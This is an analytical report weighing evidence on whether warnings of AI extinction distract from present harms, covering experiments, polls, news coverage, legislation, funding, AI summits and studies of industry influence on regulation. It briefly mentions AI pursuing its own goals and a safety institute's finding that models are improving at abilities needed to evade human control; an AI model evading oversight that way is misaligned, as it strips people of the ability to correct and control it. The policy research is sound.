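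An experiment on the public also can't show how extinction warnings affect legislators, editors or grantmakers, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

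### Making people choose

In a *forced-choice* experiment, participants can't rate everything highly. For example, researchers could show people either extinction headlines or no headlines, then ask them to divide a regulator's ten testers between catastrophic risks and present harms. Suppose people who saw no headlines assigned six testers to present harms and people who saw extinction headlines assigned four. The warnings would have shifted two testers to catastrophic risks, even if both groups thought biased hiring software was equally harmful.

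Because the number of testers is fixed, such an experiment would exaggerate the conflict if the warnings also made people want a larger regulator. To allow for this, the researchers would have to ask people how many testers the regulator should have before asking them to divide up the testers.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to a forced-choice experiment by asking some participants to rank outcomes by impact and, in May, also by likelihood. They write that immediate harms remained top priorities even for people who had read about extinction. The main article gives no figures for the rankings, but they have published their data, so other researchers can check this claim.

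Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose, though without first varying what they read. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*, in which each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

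Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Those messages also describe a catastrophe, so difficulty picturing a danger may put people off more than its scale does. Trippenbach and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people avoid reminders of their own death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

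Each theme had only three messages, so a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

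### Why a weak message need not be a distraction

This result doesn't establish that extinction warnings are too weak to influence anyone and therefore can't distract them, as defenders could argue, or that the warnings waste public attention, as critics could argue.

Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition about chatbots and children, and 10% would sign one about extinction. The extinction petition is less persuasive, but it is a distraction only if hearing about it first makes fewer people sign the one about children, say 30% instead of 40%. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test this, because everyone chose from the same pool of messages and no group was kept from seeing the extinction ones.

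A warning that fails to persuade the public could still distract an editor or a minister. And if a very persuasive warning made people more suspicious of AI companies in general, as results from the February headline experiment tentatively suggest, it might not distract them at all.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. They write as people moved by early warnings of mortal danger, but they concluded that such warnings would not build a mass movement. They advise campaigning on jobs and children and pressing for measures that would also help prevent a catastrophe, such as independent audits. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only something shallow, like age limits on chatbots. If campaigners followed this advice, their fear of catastrophe would lead them to give present harms more publicity, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

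### Polls in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the public had heard far more about the risk of extinction from AI than Hoes and Gilardi's participants had in 2024, because of that September's dispute over slowing frontier AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Quinnipiac University on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

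Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe the risk exists. That is reasonable as long as nobody assumes they think it is a large one. A person can be somewhat concerned about a very unlikely event because it would be so terrible. As Roser himself warns, survey answers can shift a good deal with the wording, and other questions about extinction produced much lower numbers:

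- In October, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.
- Around the start of June, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
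- In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

Jain's June poll also measured whether voters prioritized AI, separately from whether they thought extinction likely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost everyone who thought extinction likely did not name it.

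When pollsters asked about several dangers at once, present or near-term harms usually worried more people than extinction did. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%) and of increased inequality (66% against 36%). That fits the idea that the two worries go together, but a general distrust of AI, or of the Trump administration's handling of it, could produce the same pattern.

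Quinnipiac University also asked people to choose, and found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar ranking in mid-September. But the choice doesn't separate present harms from extinction, since people could use AI either for fraud or to start a pandemic.

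In an October Associated Press-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. It is hard to attribute the 64% to the September warnings, because YouGov (2026) had already found in May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. The two pollsters use different methods, so the figures don't show a decline either. People may also want AI to slow down because they worry about their jobs, not because they fear extinction.

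### Did worry about present harms fall?

To find out whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries, pollsters would need to have asked the same questions about extinction and present harms before and after the warnings. YouGov did something similar in 2025. Over a few months, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose, and slightly more people were very concerned about particular effects of AI, but the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell.

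Other survey series cover only attitudes to AI in general or its effects on jobs and daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) tracks expected job losses, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) compares Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls.

| Share of Americans who say | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 |
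| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Birnbaum) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| The same question about daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

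Most of these numbers rose while extinction was becoming a more familiar subject. Only the last row compares figures from before and after the September dispute, and its two-point change is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about human survival but gave no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell from its polls whether that concern grew over the same months. None of the questions in the table is about discrimination or surveillance, the harms that critics most often say the public overlooks.

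Even a complete series of polls would leave the cause uncertain. Between 2024 and 2026, AI models became much more capable and more people had reason to fear for their jobs, which could have raised both kinds of worry. Concern about present harms might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Polls can't rule that out, because no comparable public went without the warnings.

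## Attention, funding and law since 2023

Testing the claim that talk of extinction has drawn news coverage, funding or laws away from present harms requires looking at what institutions did. Erich Grunewald made an early attempt in late 2023, after noticing that people on both sides kept asserting their views without evidence. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

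### Grunewald's check

Interest in existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023, between the March letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement at the end of May. If concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, those harms should have lost attention or money around then. Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of ethics advocates and grants to ethics organisations. He also considered whether fear of a distant climate catastrophe had distracted people from air pollution, but doubted that the comparison was strong evidence.

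Grunewald's search data covered 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. Searches for 11 of them were higher after the spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the first warnings. But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so he also estimated the effect of interest in existential risk while holding general interest in AI constant. For ten topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose with interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright and for "AI ethics" fell, by about 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations.

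Grunewald names only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but his confidence interval for "AI ethics" also excludes zero. Both effects are small, and most searches about copyright are unrelated to AI. Still, the two gains were for a critic and a campaign group, while the two losses were for subjects. Public controversy may make critics better known without making people read more about the harm they describe, though four results are too few to establish that.

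The estimates also assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, though a lawsuit or a new product in the same month could easily have done so. Grunewald himself called the estimates weak evidence. On policy, he relied on Biden's executive order and a series of bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. Trump has since revoked the order, and legislators can introduce a bill without doing much to pass it. Grunewald's check covered little more than half a year, which is a short time in which to detect changes in foundation funding, and especially in legislation.

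### Newspapers

Existential risk has received a fairly small share of the news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the negative effects of AI reported in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles, discrimination in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6% and economic harm, including job losses, in 25.3%. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9%, so Bender has more reason than most critics to complain that the press overlooks her subject.

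These shares cover the whole period, so they can't show whether discrimination's share fell relative to extinction's after the spring of 2023. They are also rough, because a language model did the sorting, and the researchers found that about 15% of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong.

A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), does follow the change over time. It covers 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers, the last of them from October 2023. The main argument concerned a short-term risk in 31 pieces and a long-term risk in 11, while the other 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased much more. Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them. One of the researchers had co-written one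 of the 74 pieces, which argued that AI scares hide the real problems, so her colleagues classified it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. More of them also mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which, so readers can't tell whether the writer is worried about biased algorithms or human extinction.

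### Parliaments and official documents

For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including both proposals and laws in force. The table lists some of the risks they looked for. A document "with detail" sets out specific measures against the risk instead of mentioning it in passing.

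| Risk | Documents | Share of 684 | With detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

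Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals, the danger critics usually call science fiction. But weapons and mass harm appear in more documents than discrimination. Whether Washington has paid too much attention to catastrophe therefore depends partly on whether one counts terrorists' use of chatbots as an existential risk. The collection also leaves out general laws, such as civil rights laws, that protect people from discrimination without mentioning AI. A language model classified these documents too, and MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same collection, warns that the model did not properly understand one of the categories, "governance failure".

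State officials have shown even less interest in runaway AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the research literature used for comparison did. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 13%.

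The committees wrote much more about AI's benefits than about any of its risks. Parliaments have a similar bias. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work. Such discussion grew but still made up under 1% of speeches in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to promote and invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, and only 2.3% to compensate workers who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg did not measure talk of extinction, so they can't say whether such talk held back the debate about jobs. But politicians who neglect displaced workers are probably thinking about growth more often than about superintelligence.

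In the US Congress, much of this attention also goes to the rivalry with China. The LessWrong post *What Washington says about AGI* describes an attempt to have language models research and score every member's public statements, a method its author admits is noisy. Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) seriously, and several of those worried only about China getting it first.

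Some of the politicians most alarmed about advanced AI also work on nearer harms. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have sponsored one bill to protect children from chatbots and another to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In September 2026, he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). These senators don't seem to have dropped either subject, although their staff still have to decide which bill to work on first.

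In Britain, concern about extinction from AI has reached Parliament but may achieve little there. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, had about three people working on outreach to Parliament in 2025 and early 2026. Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence followed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In one, in January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones called control "the key issue" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

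Meanwhile, the government had not introduced the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models, as a speaker complained in a debate reported in Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*. In June 2026 the Lords also discussed AI's effect on human relationships and society, the subject of Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament's discussion of extinction had not yet led to a law that could displace one on present harms.

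### What a trend can establish

Attention to present harms did not collapse after the spring of 2023, which counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that talk of extinction pushes all other issues off the agenda. But, as with the polls, a rise in attention doesn't rule out distraction.

Article counts alone can't show whether the extinction warnings increased or reduced coverage of biased algorithms, because ChatGPT may also have affected it. In a hypothetical case, newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the subject before the warnings and 150 afterwards. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the number to 200, the warnings reduced it by 50; if only to 120, they added 30.

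Comparing countries could help researchers identify the cause. If extinction dominated the news in one country but hardly appeared in another where people used ChatGPT just as much, a difference in their coverage of bias would be evidence of whether the attention to extinction had an effect. A fall in coverage of bias during the week after the extinction statement would also be easier to attribute to the statement than a fall over three years, in which governments changed and the technology improved. None of the studies of newspapers and parliaments described here makes such a comparison.

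### Money

The sums people quote in this dispute are hard to compare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one argument for existential risk, states that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk in 2024. Journalists drew attention to the gift that year, but Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had made it in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 can't have prompted it.

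| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | over $600 million | One donation in cryptocurrency |
| Pledge by ten American philanthropies, November 2023 | over $200 million | Future spending on present harms, with no timetable |
| British task force on advanced models, 2023 | £100 million | Public money for research and testing, on existential risk and much else |
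| Ford Foundation grants to two ethics groups, August 2023 | $2.4 million | Two grants that run for two or three years |

No comparable funding totals exist for work on existential risk and work on present harms. An institute can spend a large gift over decades, while a pledge may include money that a foundation would have given anyway. AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't publish what they spend on existential risk. Much of the work is also hard to classify, since a method for finding out why a model gave a certain answer could help with both biased decisions and deceptive models. Regulators who handle employment discrimination usually pay for any work on hiring software out of their ordinary budgets.

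Critics claim that existential risk takes money away from work on present harms. Changes in grants to organisations that do this work are better evidence for testing that claim than funding totals, because even perfect totals would only show which cause has more money. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which both fund AI ethics.

In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Ford's funding for two leading critics of the extinction warnings therefore rose soon after the warnings became famous. This offers only limited reassurance, because both groups already had Ford's support, and the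 figures would not include a new organisation that failed to find its first donor.

### Bletchley Park

The best evidence for the distraction claim is the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A summit has limited time, and three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with matters connected to existential risk, such as loss of control. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

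Over 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the closed-door event was concentrating on remote existential risks while marginalising the workers and communities whom AI affected most. Swoboda and colleagues mention similar complaints from two executives. Aidan Gomez criticised the summit's focus, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted current problems to have people's full attention. Strict rules on advanced models could have hurt both men's companies, but not the unions.

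The organisers had written at the outset that their focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" and that existing international and domestic processes could handle those risks better. Grunewald thought this reasonable, just as an international environmental conference might focus on climate change rather than litter. He still counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

That defence depends on whether the government's domestic processes handled the wider risks, and the record is mixed. The Online Safety Act became law a week before the summit and made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. In October the government offered up to £400,000 in a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems, far less than the £100 million for its task force. It had decided in March to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply principles such as fairness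 without any new legal duty. A data protection bill before Parliament would have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions about people.

These choices gave critics good reason to doubt that someone else was addressing present harms. But both the March policy and the data bill came before the extinction statement, and ministers defended them as good for innovation. A government that wanted light regulation to promote growth would probably have made the same choices even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The summit may have made the choices easier to defend, because Sunak could appear to take AI's dangers seriously at little cost to business.

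Discussions in the summit's closed sessions also differed from the agenda. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* cites a Bloomberg report that participants mostly agreed on addressing nearer-term harms. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said people worried about existential risk had realised they needed those who warn about immediate harms "as allies". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the AI Safety Institute that Britain launched around the summit did have a broad remit. The British Embassy in Washington told Platformer that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

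### Later summits

The next summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, gave work, culture and the public interest their own places on the programme, and used the occasion to announce €109 billion of AI investment. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and chose "people, planet and progress" as its guiding themes.

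If existential risk had been taking time from present harms, present harms should have gained when existential risk lost its place on the agenda. To some extent they did, since the Paris declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI. But the United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. The change helped investment more than it helped either the existential-risk camp or the present-harms camp. Amodei called Paris a missed opportunity, as the unions had called Bletchley.

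### New instructions for the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute remained concerned about the risk of losing control of AI. A speaker in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes its warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and a House of Lords Library briefing cites its December 2025 report, which found improvement in some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control. The institute's work therefore still covered extreme risk but no longer covered fairness, which is close to what critics had feared in 2023. However, the government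 also kept fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, in the institute's remit, so it selected the work for its relevance to security and crime, regardless of whether the harm was present or future.

In the United States, both camps lost ground at first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, ran an AI safety institute with help from outside researchers. In early 2025 it sent those researchers new terms that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and asked them to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". Migineishvili and colleagues describe how the Trump administration was then dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it regarded as barriers to innovation.

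In June 2025 the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but had it continue testing models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. As in Britain, the part of the safety camp's programme that officials could describe as national security survived better than work on fairness did.

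Safety and fairness both lost support under a new government that disliked them, but fairness lost more. The 2024 election is enough to explain this, so the decline doesn't show that either concern had been supporting the other. It does suggest that present harms don't automatically regain attention when officials stop talking about safety.

### Counting state laws

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count that rose from one law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. The count doesn't divide the laws by subject, and there is no reliable tally of how many address present harms or catastrophic risk. Many would fit neither group, such as a law that sets up a committee to study AI, while a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies could fit both.

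Few laws are aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from the most capable models. California and New York had each passed one by the end of 2025. Even if only a quarter of the 131 laws dealt with present harms, they would outnumber those two by about 16 to one.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about catastrophe now dominates the work of state legislatures. But a short law against deepfakes in election advertising takes much less effort to pass than a law on frontier models, and some of the laws in such a count don't yet protect anyone. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but in 2025, before it took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 2026.

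## What interviews and coded news reports show about industry influence

Companies do much of their persuading over dinner and in private meetings, and nobody publishes a record of what they say. A list of laws doesn't show who shaped them or who persuaded a legislature to postpone one. Researchers have therefore interviewed people with direct knowledge of policymaking, searched news reports for signs of influence, and analysed what companies write to government agencies. They have found many attempts to weaken or avoid rules, a few signs that companies use rules against competitors, and hardly any use of extinction warnings for either purpose.

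### What experts thought companies wanted

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews about policy on general-purpose AI, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, five researchers, and people at ten advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, four of them in Europe. They found interviewees through published lists, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of political views. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees remained anonymous, which probably made them franker but prevents readers from checking their interests.

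Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses that use a model but not on its developer. One European researcher described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by defining "open source" very broadly and raising the computing power threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

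Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive said AI developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory moats because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. An economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The economist's reason has held up better than the executive's, which no longer applies because OpenAI and Anthropic had grown enough by autumn 2026 to prepare to sell shares to the public.

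The former congressional staffer came closer to the entry-barrier explanation, suggesting that large companies may want to raise rivals' costs by having the law require what they already do. One researcher thought some companies support regulation because they sincerely put public safety first. The foundation's grantmakers thought a company might back a rule to gain a political advantage over a competitor that was doing something unpopular.

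Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. There was little policy to capture at the time, since no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The experts also disagreed about what such rules should achieve, which makes capture harder to identify. Together they named 14 goals, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

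Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that capture has happened while lawmakers are still debating. They cite a study of Boston's taxi trade, where talk of regulatory capture helped justify deregulation. This lends some support to their suspicion that some corporate accusations of capture serve the accuser. Besides LeCun, their examples include Andreessen, his firm's written evidence to the House of Lords, and Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, also stood to gain from light rules on open-weight models.

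### Channels of influence

The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table below gives the results for eight of these ways.

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with lawmakers |
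| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians adopting the views of a chief executive they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

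These numbers count the interviews in which an expert considered a channel important. They don't measure how well the channel works, and the table may have prompted experts to mention channels they would not have thought of on their own.

*Agenda-setting* means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all. The experts described companies telling officials that regulation would harm national security or the economy, that safety and innovation are opposites, and that open source drives growth. Companies also held workshops to tell policymakers which risks mattered. The former staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage, and compared debating them to disputing the military's strategy using the military's own statistics.

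None of the agenda-setting tactics that Wei and colleagues report involves a warning of extinction. One researcher said executives who opposed regulation would instead play down concerns, describing critics from outside the industry as out of date and claiming that the engineers who build AI aren't worried because they understand it.

An AI ethics researcher did describe a kind of distraction, complaining that the heavy focus on generated text and images let military, police and surveillance uses escape attention, and that companies treated demographic diversity in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of ethics. In this account, a small present problem draws attention away from larger present ones. People who make the distraction claim normally blame concern about extinction instead.

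Academic capture can happen without anyone being dishonest because, as the former staffer pointed out, a company can support people who already hold convenient views instead of paying others to change theirs. The AI ethics researcher recalled standing with critics of corporate influence at an academic conference and asking how many had ever had a connection with Google DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

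Public statements may be a poor guide to what companies want. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, an executive's public call for rules may be made only for appearances, and it is weak evidence of a plan to obtain strict ones.

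The interviews describe early 2024, and some details are now out of date. Only four experts at the time considered donations an important channel of influence. Birhane and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, technology investors and executives had pledged tens of millions of dollars to political groups promoting industry-friendly policies. The interviewees were also a convenience sample, and Wei and colleagues looked only for harmful influence by companies, leaving out cases where industry's advice improved a policy.

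### What companies write to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the comments they receive. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced companies can exploit this procedure by submitting so much technical material that they gain control of the discussion. She calls this *information capture*. AI seems especially vulnerable to it because companies know much more about the technology than officials do.

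In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664. Most of those they dropped were shorter than two pages or were copies from mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

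Only individuals cited less evidence than businesses. In comments of equal length, universities included about 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, about six times as often as research articles. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

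A flood of self-serving research would be another form of information capture. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of commenters' citations to their own work: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' data, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, however, nearly two-thirds of it had not yet been peer reviewed, a larger share than for universities or civil society groups.

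Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But a company that can meet privately with an official has less need to cite sources in public comments. Tran and colleagues also did not examine the content of the websites that businesses cite, which could include detailed technical reports.

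Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy could be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence the same companies provide. That is possible, but the comments might also contain little evidence because legal departments were busy. The results count against one method of capture, but the researchers did not record whether each comment asked for stricter or looser rules, or whether it changed anything.

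### The arguments companies use

Birhane and colleagues took a different approach and looked for signs of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation. With the help of research on tobacco, oil and drug companies, they drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
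- conflicting involvement, such as officials who take jobs in the industry or own shares in it
- market influence, such as setting standards through a friendly consortium
- elusion of law, such as ignoring a law or misinterpreting it
- epistemic and discourse influence, meaning influence over research and public debate

They then applied the list to 100 articles and found 249 instances. The largest categories were influence over research and debate, and elusion of law, which covered disputes about copyright, privacy, competition and labour law.

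The annotators also wrote down, in their own words, any argument in an article that served to justify capture. They found such arguments in 49 of the articles and sorted them into 11 groups. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about "red tape", in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of losing an AI race, were third, followed by competitiveness in 12 articles and complaints about inconsistent rules in seven. The rarer arguments included claims that the technology should mature before it is regulated, that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves, and that lawmakers don't understand AI.

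None of the 11 groups of arguments concerns extinction or safety, and all of them are reasons to have fewer rules, later rules or none. If companies had been using extinction to argue for a licence that only they could obtain, an argument like "AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build" should have appeared. The annotators could have recorded it because they weren't choosing from a fixed list.

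But the search may have missed some examples. It began in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and kept only articles whose titles contained certain words, including "regulat", "summit", "Musk" and "OpenAI" but not "safety", "risk" or "extinction". Still, 26 of the articles came from the months around the Bletchley Park summit, when extinction was a prominent subject and the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

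Three of the 27 mechanisms are related to extinction warnings. "Ethics washing" covers companies that claim to protect safety but do little about it, and "hyping technologies" covers speculative claims about what AI can do. An annotator might have put an extinction warning under either label, but neither distinguishes such warnings from ordinary public relations. The third, "undermining risks/harms", covers companies that make AI seem less dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the capture claim.

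### How much the count can show

The figure of 249 has been repeated more widely than the method behind it justifies. Two members of the team read each article independently. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. The low rate of exact agreement is less alarming than it looks, because they had 27 options to choose from, but complete disagreement on about a third of the articles is more serious.

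The annotators then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. One annotator saw a reported partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The other disagreed, so they narrowed the definition to explicit threats and removed the label. This is a sensible way to improve definitions, but it can't show that another team reading the same articles would also have arrived at a figure near 249.

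The choice of articles affected the results too. The researchers drew 25 at random from articles on AI regulation that they had shared among themselves. The other 75, all from Reuters, came from a systematic search around four events: the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in ten of the first 25 articles but only two of the other 75. The first group averaged 3.2 instances of industry influence per article and the second 2.3, and 11 articles in the second group contained none.

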